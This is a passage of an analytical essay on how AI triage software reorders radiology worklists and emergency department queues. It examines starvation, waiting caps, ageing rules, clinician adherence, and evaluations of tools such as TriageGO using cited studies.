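The result doesn't transfer directly to triage, because these classes are short and long jobs rather than urgent and non-urgent ones, and a radiology department isn't trying to minimise the number of people waiting. But the FDA model gives a similar result if only the waits of patients with the condition count. At a load of 0.8, lowering sensitivity by one percentage point adds about 28 seconds to their average wait, while lowering specificity by one point adds about 7. The difference per mistake is much larger, because in 1,000 scans the drop in sensitivity causes one more missed patient, while the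 drop in specificity causes nine more false alarms.

False alarms matter more when the unflagged scans include other emergencies. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a clinic whose software flags blocked brain arteries but not bleeding around the brain. In the model, readings take 30 minutes on average and the load is 0.8. Patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without one. At that setting, patients with bleeding waited less than 15 minutes longer. When the software was set to flag more scans, their extra wait grew to about 50 minutes.

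In the model, a patient with a blocked artery always saved more time than a patient with bleeding lost, but there were about four patients with bleeding for each one with a blocked artery. If each of the four waits 50 minutes longer, they lose 200 minutes in total. The patient with the blocked artery can save at most 120 minutes, which is the full wait without the software. A hospital that measures only the condition its software looks for would see the shorter waits and miss the longer ones.

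Once software also flags the second condition, all flags can be treated alike or ranked by condition. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two approaches. Ranking generally saved more time for patients with the top-ranked condition but caused longer delays for lower-ranked patients, including some with other urgent conditions.

### Where real queues depart from the model

The conservation law is not quite correct when several people serve the same queue, because the order can change the total wait a little as well as redistribute it. Dijkstra's counterexample has two servers and three jobs that arrive together. Suppose two radiologists have two 10-minute scans and one 20-minute scan, and each wait is multiplied by the length of the scan. If they start with the two short scans, the long one waits 10 minutes, for a weighted total of 200. If they start with the long scan and a short one, the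 other short one waits 10 minutes, for a total of 100.

The law also requires that the order of service not change the total amount of work. This condition fails when callers hang up, because their work disappears and the average wait of those who remain may get shorter. It also fails when patients get sicker in the queue and then need more of a doctor's time.

Software can add work too. Thompson and colleagues note that a radiologist may spend longer on a false alarm, looking for whatever triggered it. If each false alarm took two extra minutes, a load of 0.95 would rise to about 0.97, and the average wait would grow by more than half. Total waiting time would then increase rather than only shift between groups, and unflagged patients would do most of the extra waiting.

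The formulas also assume that staff follow the order on the screen, which only field studies can establish. They give average waits, which can hide a few extremely long ones. They describe a queue that has settled down, with scans arriving at a steady average rate, so a formula based on a department's daily average load would understate the waits during an evening rush.

When load stays above 1, unflagged scans have no long-run average wait. Virtamo notes that the queues below some priority level then grow without bound, while those above it can remain short. The department that gets 100 scans a day and has staff to read 30 has a load above 1.

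## Indefinite waiting at the bottom and rules that limit it

The department that can read 30 of its 100 daily scans reads the 17 flagged scans first. It then has time for only 13 of the other 83, so the unflagged backlog grows by 70 a day. If radiologists take unflagged scans in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of day 10 waits about 54 days, and one that arrives at the end of day 20 waits about 108.

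This is starvation, a term from computing for when a low-priority case waits without limit because higher-priority work keeps arriving. It happens here because scans arrive faster than radiologists can read them (total load is above 1), but flagged scans alone do not (their load is below 1). Flagged scans therefore keep their short waits, and only the unflagged queue grows. Radiologists eventually reach each unflagged scan, but the waits have no upper limit. If they ranked every scan by its exact score instead, they would never reach some scans.

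When load is below 1, waits at the bottom can be very long but are finite. In the FDA example, unflagged scans waited nearly four hours on average at a load of 0.95, but the radiologist read all of them. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) points out that it can be hard to tell over a short period whether load is just below or just above 1. The age of the oldest unread scan over several weeks is a better sign than the average wait, since it keeps rising only if the queue is overloaded.

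### A maximum wait

The simplest remedy is a waiting cap, which moves a case to the front once it has waited a set time. Britain's National Health Service introduced its four-hour target for emergency departments partly because staff had constantly pushed patients with minor injuries and illnesses to the back of the queue, according to *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*.

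Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested a cap in a simulation of a Hamburg university hospital. They took the timing of X-rays and reports from 1,408 examinations and the frequency of each finding from another 600. A neural network looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. These are the times from X-ray to finished report, in minutes:

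| | Order of arrival | AI priority | AI priority with cap | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, average | 80.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 | 30.3 |
| Pneumothorax, maximum | 890 | 1,178 | 979 | 320 |
| Congestion, average | 80.5 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 35.2 |
| Congestion, maximum | 916 | 2,018 | 1,357 | 510 |
| Normal X-ray, average | 80.2 | 113.9 | 114.4 | 131.5 |
| Normal X-ray, maximum | 940 | 2,093 | 1,412 | 2,087 |

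AI priority more than halved the average time for pneumothorax but made the longest wait almost five hours longer, because the network missed 18% of these cases. The cap cut that maximum by more than three hours and added only 2.9 minutes to the average, which seems worthwhile. The longest wait for pneumothorax was still an hour and a half longer than under order of arrival, so Baltruschat and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the cap brought it back to the current standard. For congestion, the longest wait was more than seven hours longer. Each maximum also depends on a single X-ray, so a high percentile would have been a more reliable measure.

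A more sensitive network did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised its sensitivity for pneumothorax from 82% to 95%, the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. The likely reason is that the few cases the network still missed had to wait behind more false alarms. (The paper's abstract quotes this maximum alongside the 35.6-minute average, which comes from the less sensitive setting.)

The simulated radiologist cleared the whole worklist once every 24 hours, so no X-ray could wait indefinitely. A cap on waiting time is more dangerous when staff cannot clear the queue, because cases that reach the cap go ahead of new urgent ones. Baltruschat and colleagues warn that if the cap is too short, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority.

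### Credit for time waited

An ageing rule gradually raises a case's priority as it waits. Suppose every scan gains one point a minute and urgent scans start 60 points ahead of routine ones. However long the queue gets, an urgent scan then goes ahead of any routine scan that arrived less than an hour before it, but behind those that arrived earlier.

Kleinrock (1964), in *A delay dependent queue discipline*, proposed that each case start at zero and gain points at a constant rate set by its class. Whenever staff become free, they take the case with the most points. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013) named this rule the accumulating priority queue in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*.

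If urgent scans gain 4 points per minute and routine scans gain 1, a routine scan that has waited 60 minutes outranks any urgent scan that has waited less than 15. Suppose a routine scan arrives at 9:00 and an urgent one at 9:50. At 10:00 the routine scan has 60 points and the urgent one has 40, so a radiologist who becomes free then opens the routine scan. If both are still waiting at 10:10, the urgent scan has 80 points and the routine one has 70, so the urgent scan is opened first.

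An urgent scan can overtake a routine one only if it arrives during the first three quarters of the routine scan's wait. This limits how much new work can go ahead of a routine scan. In the FDA example at a load of 0.8, the average wait for an unflagged scan falls from 47.3 minutes to 40 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.155), or 45.3, if radiologists always finish the scan they are reading. Formulas from Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, give these average waits in minutes:

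| | Load 0.5 | Load 0.8 | Load 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, strict priority | 5.5 | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| Flagged, rates of 4 and 1 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 63.4 |
| Unflagged, strict priority | 11.1 | 47.3 | 232.9 |
| Unflagged, rates of 4 and 1 | 10.8 | 45.3 | 220.5 |

At a load of 0.95, ageing makes flagged scans wait an average of 52 minutes longer and saves each unflagged scan about 12 minutes. The saving per scan is smaller because there are four times as many unflagged scans and the conservation law keeps the total waiting time the same. These averages understate the benefit of ageing if its purpose is to prevent a few extreme waits. They still show that an ageing rate that seems harmless in a quiet department can delay flagged scans substantially when the department is busy.

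Kleinrock and Finkelstein also showed that raising the time waited to a power adds little, because the simple version gives the same order of service once its rates are adjusted. If priority grows with the square of the time waited, for example, rates of 16 and 1 produce exactly the same order as rates of 4 and 1 in the simple version.

Delaying ageing does not help urgent patients much either. In *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, Bilodeau and Stanford (2020) considered targets such as seeing 85% of low-priority patients within an hour. If these patients gain no points at first, they must gain them faster later to meet the target. In the cases studied, urgent patients waited longer on average under this arrangement than when ageing began immediately.

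Ageing can make such a target achievable only within a limited range of loads. Strict priority already meets the target at lower loads, and even first come, first served misses it at higher loads. Bilodeau and Stanford note that most real emergency departments are very busy, so many of them may be too busy for tuning the rates to help.

### When more work arrives than staff can do

No ordering rule can stop a backlog from growing when load is above 1. It can only change whose waits grow. Suppose a radiologist reads six scans an hour, while two urgent and five routine scans arrive. The backlog grows by one scan an hour. Ignoring random variation, the scans that the radiologist is opening after 10 and 24 hours have waited this many minutes:

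| | Urgent, 10 hours | Routine, 10 hours | Urgent, 24 hours | Routine, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | under 10 | 120 | under 10 | 288 |
| Rates of 4 and 1 | 27 | 109 | 65 | 262 |
| One-hour head start | 43 | 103 | 163 | 223 |
| Cap of 90 minutes | 75 | 90 | 206 | 206 |
| First come, first served | 86 | 86 | 206 | 206 |

The cap works for seven and a half hours. Then five routine scans an hour start to reach it, which leaves time for only one of the two urgent scans that arrive each hour. Three hours later, the urgent scans have also waited 90 minutes, and the radiologist is again reading everything in order of arrival. A hospital that tested the cap on an ordinary day would not see this happen.

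The head start becomes less useful as the backlog grows, because urgent scans always wait one hour less than routine ones. With accumulation rates of 4 and 1, urgent scans wait a quarter as long as routine ones, but both waits keep growing. Oz and colleagues therefore propose keeping the lowest class strictly below the others and using accumulating priority only among the higher classes. In one of their simulations, a surge of low-priority patients lengthened every queue under accumulating priority, and switching to strict priority shortened the urgent queues again.

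Oz and colleagues' proposal protects urgent patients by letting the lowest class wait indefinitely. They suggest that reasonably priced private treatment could relieve pressure on the queue by drawing some patients away. That may work for someone who needs a hip replacement, but it does little for someone the triage nurse has wrongly put in the lowest class.

Kleinrock and Finkelstein's results suggest the opposite. Suppose harm grows with the square of a class's average wait, and an urgent case counts ten times as much as a routine one with the same wait. If both take equally long to handle, then by their formula strict priority is best up to a load of 0.9, and ageing is best above it. At 0.95, urgent cases should gain points about 19 times as fast as routine ones, and the best ratio falls towards 10 as load approaches 1.

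Kleinrock and Finkelstein treat a very long routine wait as a serious harm in itself, whereas Oz and colleagues give priority to seeing the most acute patients on time. Until a department decides how much harm a long routine wait does, it has no good basis for choosing either the rates or the load at which to abandon them.

### Reserved capacity

A department can also reserve some staff time for low-priority cases. In the last example, reserving four of the six readings an hour for routine scans would change little, because the two urgent scans that arrive each hour already leave four readings free. If the department reserved five, the radiologist could read only one urgent scan an hour, and after ten hours would be opening urgent scans that had waited five hours.

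Reservation matters most when urgent work alone could fill the day. If six urgent scans arrived every hour, strict priority would leave no time for routine ones. Reserving one reading an hour for routine scans would keep them moving, but the urgent backlog would grow by one scan an hour.

DeHollander, Karwan and Casucci (2025), in *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*, simulated a milder version in a 30-bed emergency department. One doctor took low-acuity patients first whenever any were waiting, while the others ranked all patients by acuity plus a small credit for time. This left low-acuity patients' average stay unchanged at 188 minutes and lengthened mid-acuity patients' average stay by 10 minutes, to 213. The ranking rule may already have given low-acuity patients enough access that reserving a doctor for them did not shorten their stays.

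In the same simulation, accumulating priority shortened low-acuity patients' average stay from 190 minutes under strict acuity order to 184, but the threshold for the longest 1% of their stays rose from 385 to 427 minutes. This is surprising because an ageing rule is meant to limit the longest waits. It is weak evidence against ageing, however, because the figures include treatment time and DeHollander and colleagues describe them as illustrative.

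### Whether emergency staff already count time waited

Staff may apply their own ageing rule even if the triage scale has none. Ding, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, studied more than 186,000 admissions at four emergency departments in the Vancouver area. All four had a separate fast-track line for levels 4 and 5, so they examined how staff chose between level-2 and level-3 patients. The Canadian scale sets a target wait of 15 minutes for 95% of level-2 patients and 30 minutes for 90% of level-3 patients.

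When level-2 and level-3 patients were both waiting, staff chose a level-3 patient 57.1% of the time. Level 3 had roughly three times as many patients, so this figure doesn't show that staff preferred less urgent patients. In a statistical model of each choice that accounted for the patient's complaint, age and other details, level-2 patients generally had priority, but a longer wait could put a level-3 patient ahead.

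At first, waiting strongly raised a patient's odds of being chosen next, but the effect then almost disappeared. In one department, each extra minute raised a level-2 patient's odds by about 35% during the first 13.6 minutes and by about 0.1% after that. For level 3, the drop came after 18 to 20 minutes in all four departments. Average waits were 22 to 37 minutes for level 2 and 42 to 78 minutes for level 3, so most patients waited well past the point where waiting longer helped them.

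Ding and colleagues suggest that the targets may explain this pattern. A department's score depends on the share of patients it sees on time, so once a patient has missed the target, seeing that patient next does not improve the score. The departments faced no financial penalty for missing targets, but their results were public. Alternatively, patients whom staff had passed over several times may have looked less ill in ways the records did not capture. Either way, this informal ageing did little to help the patients who had waited longest, whom a formal rule would protect.

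Removing the targets from view may not help. *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System* compared waits at a German hospital before and after it replaced the time targets shown to staff with a priority list. Average waits and lengths of stay increased. The hospital changed its whole information system at the same time, so unfamiliar software could account for some or all of the increase.

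## Whether staff follow the order they are shown

The FDA queue model assumes that radiologists follow the order on the screen, although they can treat it as advice. If radiologists ignored the order, software that rearranges the list should save no more time than software that only sends an alert.

In a systematic review of 38 studies, Momin and colleagues (2025) compared software that reorders the list with software that only sends a notification. The review found that reordering tools cut the time to a report by 43.7% and notification-only tools cut it by 7.6%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

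This large gap suggests that radiologists do tend to read what is at the top of the list. But the comparison was between different studies, and nobody randomly assigned hospitals to one kind of tool. The hospitals that reordered their lists may have had longer queues, fewer radiologists or patients with different conditions. A hospital where reports take three hours can save more time than one where they take 30 minutes, whichever tool it uses.

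Two studies of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung) show how hard it is to compare the tools across hospitals. Batra and colleagues studied software that reordered the list. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE* reports that it saved an average of 12.3 minutes on scans that showed a clot. In a prospective study by Rothenberg and colleagues, the average time to a report fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* quotes the researchers as recommending that future studies integrate the AI into the worklist, which suggests that theirs did not. The two results fit the pattern in the review, but the savings differ by only about four minutes. We can't conclude that reordering worked better just because only Batra's result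 was statistically significant.

### When there is little queue to reorder

Field results vary widely even for the same condition. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) lists several. Schmuelling and colleagues found a saving of 7 minutes that was probably due to chance (p = 0.911). Savage and colleagues (2024) found no significant change for clots discovered on scans ordered for another reason. For these clots, Topff and colleagues found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment in which the time to detect brain bleeds fell from 512 minutes to 19.

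A study that finds no saving could mean that radiologists ignored the order, or that the queue was too short for the order to matter. Thompson's group, which includes the FDA researchers behind the queue model, found evidence for the second explanation in 11,252 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at one academic hospital. These are the average minutes from scan to first report for patients who had a clot:

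| | Before software | With software | Observed saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

In the same department, the software saved 22 minutes during working hours and almost nothing at other times. During working hours, a new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes and took about 6.2 minutes to read, which kept three radiologists busy about 95% of the time. Outside working hours, radiologists were busy only about 64% of the time, so most scans hardly waited.

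The model assumes that radiologists always take flagged scans first, but its success is only weak evidence that they did. The 95% confidence interval for the daytime saving runs from 6 to 39 minutes, which is compatible with radiologists following the flags every time or ignoring them often. The prediction also assumes three radiologists. The department usually had three or four, and a fourth would lower the daytime load to about 0.71 and the predicted saving to almost zero.

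The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original scans because their manually entered scan times were later than their report times, which probably removed many of the fastest readings. The period with the software also coincided almost entirely with the Covid-19 pandemic, when much else about hospital work changed.

### Sorting combined with drafted reports

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found much larger savings at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported on the same X-rays from a list that software had sorted into four classes. In this second session they also had to use a tool that drafted each report from the software's findings. These are the average minutes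 from the start of the session to the finished report:

| Class | X-rays | Order of arrival, no AI | Sorted list, drafted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 711 | 42 |
| Urgent | 442 | 926 | 79 |
| Nonurgent | 169 | 897 | 83 |
| Normal | 415 | 826 | 88 |
| All | 1,054 | 876 | 82 |

Sorting can't have caused most of the speedup, because moving critical X-rays up the list pushes normal ones down, and the normal ones were still finished 12 hours sooner. The draft reports cut the median time a radiologist spent on an X-ray from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, which shortened the queue for every class.

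The effect of order appears only in the differences between classes in the second session. If the radiologists had used the drafts but kept to order of arrival, critical X-rays would have taken about as long as the average X-ray, which was 82 minutes, but they took 42. By this rough estimate, sorting accounts for about 40 of the 670 minutes saved on critical X-rays, and other changes between the sessions account for the remaining 630. Sorting still halved the 82 minutes that critical X-rays would otherwise have taken, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only 28 of them.

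Faster reading doesn't explain all of the 630 minutes either, because average reading time fell by 77% while the average time to a report fell by 91%. Sridharan and colleagues think that assigning X-rays directly to radiologists also removed some administrative delay. They warn that their figures don't measure individual patients' waits, because timing started with the reporting session rather than the X-ray.

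*Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* describes a randomised test in which two radiologists worked through blocks of about 23 brain scans, with and without AI. The protocol had them report in the order of the sorted list, so the test can't show whether radiologists would choose to follow it. The software both moved emergency scans up the list and labelled them in red, so the test also couldn't separate the effect of a scan's position from the effect of its label.

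### What radiologists pick for themselves

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examined 2.4 million readings from a practice that expected its radiologists to read scans in order of arrival. The radiologists tended to bring forward scans they expected to finish quickly and scans similar to others they were reading. More experienced radiologists departed from the order more often.

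These departures slowed them down. The practice assigned scans to radiologists' queues at random, so chance determined whether a queue contained a tempting short scan. This let the researchers estimate the effect of departing from the order separately from the habits of particular radiologists. One version of their model, in an online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues, implies these costs for a radiologist at the start of their experience, compared with reading the same type of scan in its turn:

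- Skipping ahead to an ordinary scan made the reading about 8% longer.
- Skipping ahead to the scan with the shortest expected time made it about 14% longer.
- Skipping ahead to a scan similar to the last one made it about 5% longer.

Radiologists read similar scans slightly faster when the assigned order happened to put them together. But choosing which scans to group seems to take more time than grouping saves. The added time falls with experience, but so slowly in this model that a radiologist would need more than 200,000 readings to eliminate it.

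Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, reports an overall 13% increase in reading time and a loss to the practice of 2,494 hours a year. In a busy queue, such delays lengthen the wait for everyone. Suppose the radiologist in the queue model, with 10-minute readings and a load of 0.8, departs from the order for half of the scans and takes 13% longer to read those. The load would rise to 0.85, and the average wait under first come, first served would rise from 40 minutes to about 61. Taking short scans first would offset part of that increase.

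Order of arrival doesn't reflect urgency, so radiologists may have had less reason to follow it than a list sorted by risk. Ibanez and colleagues also measured speed rather than harm, and a slightly slower reading is acceptable if the scan chosen out of order shows a bleed. Radiologists departed from the order more often when queues were longer, but this offers little reassurance about the busiest days. A long queue contains more alternatives to the first scan, and a radiologist who takes the second or third has still not looked at the bottom of the list.

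Radiologists also depart from lists that do show urgency. *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, by Quiroga and colleagues, studied a platform on which off-site radiologists choose scans from a shared pool. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes the data as 2.1 million examinations from 62 hospitals, read by 115 radiologists between 2014 and 2017. Each scan had one of four priority levels. Off-site radiologists typically earn a fee per scan, however long it takes. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved were reported sooner, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. Higher-priority scans were more likely to be late when the pool held more of these low-priority scans.

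The researchers stressed that radiologists were not putting off medically urgent scans. Delays were most common in the "expedited" class, which covers patients in little medical danger who need a result for another reason, such as going home. These radiologists seem to have respected the order where the danger was obvious but followed their own interests further down the queue. Neither study suggests that departures from the order mainly helped patients who had been ranked too low.

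Radiology Business reports a proposal to hide some lower-priority scans so that radiologists see mostly high-priority ones. Quiroga said this would be invisible to the radiologists. It would probably shorten the delays, but it would also take away much of their freedom to depart from the order, which is supposed to be only advice.

### Whether a low place affects the reading

A scan's place in the list could also affect how carefully a radiologist reads it. If the software has put a scan near the bottom, the radiologist may expect it to be normal and stop looking sooner.

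The Singapore study gives some indirect evidence. Median reading time fell by 90%, from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, for X-rays that the software classed as normal, but by only 36% for critical ones. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that radiologists may sign off a normal report more readily when the AI's result matches their own. But a drafted normal report also needs less editing, so the shorter times don't prove that radiologists were less careful.

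Radiologists in the study removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the radiologists stayed vigilant. This is good evidence that they checked for false alarms. But the danger for a low-ranked X-ray is a finding that the software missed, and radiologists added findings in only 3% of cases. Either the software missed very little or the radiologists missed the same things. The same radiologists had already read every X-ray without AI, so comparing their two reports could have helped show which explanation is right, but the study did not do this.

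The other reason is the prevalence effect. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and sorting makes urgent scans rarer at the bottom of the list. In the earlier example of 100 scans, only 2 of the 10 urgent ones are among the 83 unflagged scans, so a radiologist may read 40 normal scans in a row before reaching an urgent one.

Suppose staff read all 100 scans, 10 of which have urgent findings, and the software flags 8 of those 10. Suppose also that radiologists miss 5% of urgent findings in an unsorted list. If sorting lowers this to 2% among flagged scans and raises it to 20% among the rest, the expected number of missed findings hardly changes, from 0.50 to 0.56. But radiologists are now four times as likely as before to miss the finding of an urgent patient whom the software failed to flag, and that patient has also waited longer than everyone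 higher in the queue. These error rates are invented, but they show why a department's overall accuracy could look stable while the risk shifts to a few patients.

The field evidence doesn't establish either effect for AI-ranked lists. Rothenberg and colleagues found no change in radiologists' accuracy or miss rate with AI triage, but they called for larger samples to measure missed cases properly. Simulations can't show whether list order affects how staff work if they already assume that it does or doesn't. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, for example, estimates that sorting would cut the average time to a report for abnormal X-rays by 8% to 29%, but it assumes that review time doesn't depend on a scan's place in the list.

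A hospital could test for both effects by inserting old scans with known findings at random places in the list, sometimes with a low score and sometimes with no score. If radiologists miss more findings when they see the low score, they are treating it as reassurance, and hiding scores should help. If they also miss more in long runs of normal scans when no scores are shown, hiding scores won't be enough. The hospital would then have to mix some flagged scans in with the unflagged ones, which would make those patients wait longer.

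## Machine-learning acuity scores in emergency department triage

In an emergency department, a nurse usually assigns the priority score after a few minutes with the patient. TriageGO, a tool that three departments in the northeastern United States introduced between 2021 and 2023, suggests an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level while the nurse is deciding.

### From arrival to a bed

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives by ambulance, short of breath. The nurse records his age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, existing medical problems and vital signs. From these, as Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe, the software estimates three probabilities:

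- that he will die in hospital or enter intensive care
- that he will need surgery within 12 hours of the department's decision to admit or discharge him
- that the hospital will admit him

If either of the first two is above a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it suggests 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation of the details behind it. The nurse records whether they agree and then sets the level, which can differ from the suggestion.

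All three probabilities are closer to measuring how sick a patient is than how much the patient would benefit from being seen early. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and still go home the same day, without having any of the three outcomes. The nurse has to recognise such cases without much help from the score.

The level then determines where and how long the patient waits. Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 first. They often send levels 4 and 5 to a fast track, a separate area with its own queue. Level-3 patients stay in the main queue for a bed and typically wait longest. In the Vancouver departments, waiting longer soon stopped improving their chances of being next. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, 2023) explains that a fast track keeps patients who need little time from waiting behind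 those who need a lot. The cμ rule uses the same reasoning.

Moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 can therefore shorten the wait, whereas a lower priority in a single queue would lengthen it. But it risks sending the patient to an area that isn't set up for serious illness, where nurse practitioners or physician assistants may provide the care.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured errors in triage done without AI across 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed, and counted 32.2% of visits as mis-triaged, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who later needed a critical intervention.

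This method evaluates triage decisions in hindsight. If a nurse suspects a stroke and chooses level 2, but a single scan rules it out, the visit counts as over-triage, although the suspicion may have been sound. A visit can also count as under-triage if the patient deteriorates unexpectedly after triage. Some of the 32.2% therefore reflects uncertainty that no tool could remove at triage. Sax and colleagues also counted the more serious errors separately and found about 109 under-triaged and 704 over-triaged patients per 10,000 visits.

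After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged. Under-triage rates also varied threefold between hospitals.

In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) estimated how long under-triage delays care. These are the adjusted minutes from arrival to each order:

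| | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain: CT scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleeding around the brain: blood-pressure drug | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Aortic dissection: CT scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic dissection: beta blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |

An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The triage level may not have caused all of the delay, because a patient with misleading symptoms is likely to get both a low level and a slower diagnosis.

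For patients with a major heart attack, under-triage changed the time taken to order an electrocardiogram by less than a minute. Nurses in these departments follow a rule that gets the test done quickly whatever the patient's triage level. For a condition with a fast and cheap test, a rule like this may protect patients better than a more accurate score.

### Before and after TriageGO

The main evaluation of TriageGO is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025). It covers 174,648 visits to the three departments, in the 180 days before each introduced the tool and the 180 days after. The counts that Levin and colleagues give from it show a large shift towards the less urgent levels:

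| | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length, nurses with the tool also became better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or entered intensive care. They did so while giving a smaller share of patients level 1 or 2, which suggests that they sorted patients more accurately rather than just rating everyone as more urgent.

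The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Taylor's group attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. The article also reports that the most urgent patients moved on to critical care more than two hours sooner. The triage level probably doesn't explain all of that reduction, because emergency patients often wait hours for a bed elsewhere in the hospital, as Feizi and colleagues note, and TriageGO doesn't free those beds.

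If the shares had stayed the same, about 10,500 fewer visits in the second period would have been at levels 4 and 5. More of the patients at these levels were now young, and more had chest pain. Chest pain in a young adult is usually harmless, but nearly half of the patients with aortic dissection in the Californian study had reported it. Taylor's group did not follow patients after they left the department, so nobody knows how many of those moved down came to harm. If 1% of the 10,500 had a dangerous condition, those 105 people would be far too few to affect the median length of stay.

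A before-and-after study cannot show what would have happened without the tool. The two 180-day windows span about a year, so the study compared each department with itself in the opposite season. The staggered start dates help with this, but they fall in a period when the Covid-19 pandemic was changing who came to hospital.

Visits also rose by more than 9%. Levin and colleagues argue that faster care made room for the extra patients. But if people with minor problems were returning after the pandemic, this alone would raise the number of visits, increase the share at levels 4 and 5 and shorten the median stay. Even if every additional visit had been at level 4 or 5, the share at those levels would have risen only to 30.4%, and it actually rose to 35.4%. The extra visits could explain at most a little over half of the shift. The rest would have to come from different ratings or a change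 in the mix of the other patients.

Comparing lengths of stay within each level would be misleading, because the patients in each level changed. Suppose level 3 contains one patient who stays two hours and one who stays six, and level 4 contains one who stays one hour. If the two-hour patient moves to level 4, the average stay rises from 4 hours to 6 in level 3 and from 1 hour to 1.5 in level 4, although nobody stays longer. The overall median avoids this problem, as do figures for patients grouped by what later happened to them.

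Nurses who often agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse. Taylor's group cautioned that the nurses who often agreed may have been better nurses, who could tell when the suggestion was right. At six Mount Sinai departments, a different model predicted hospital admission with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for nurses, and adding the nurses' judgement to the model did not help, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Predicting admission is a narrower task than choosing a triage level, so a nurse's impression of the patient may matter less for it.

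TriageGO's creators also helped evaluate it. The economic study by Levin and colleagues has eight authors, four of whom list an affiliation with Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer, both diagnostics companies. The study estimates that a tool that makes a crowded department 5% more efficient would pay for itself at up to $66.02 a visit if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, but only up to $4.69 if costs rise with every visit. Neither figure is evidence that the tool caused the efficiency gain. These interests are a good reason to want a randomised trial by someone else, though they don't make the results wrong.

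### The Istanbul trial

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital, randomised equally to the AI tool Infermedica, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. It reports average waits of 15, 25 and 35 minutes respectively, and 61% lower odds of dying in the department with Infermedica than with Manchester triage. The paper has too many problems to support such extraordinary results.

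The paper calls the study both randomised and observational. Seven months after data collection ended, the ethics committee approved an analysis of routine data that involved nothing beyond standard care. But the hospital normally used a three-colour scale, and the paper describes training nurses for 24 hours in three other systems and assigning patients to those systems.

The groups also don't look randomised. The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs, but it classed 9.9% of the Infermedica group and 20.0% of the Manchester group as "poor" risk, a category for severely abnormal vital signs or life-threatening symptoms. A gap that large between groups of 6,000 can't be due to chance. Either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, which could explain why more of them died, or the risk measure, supposedly the same for both groups, depended on the triage system.

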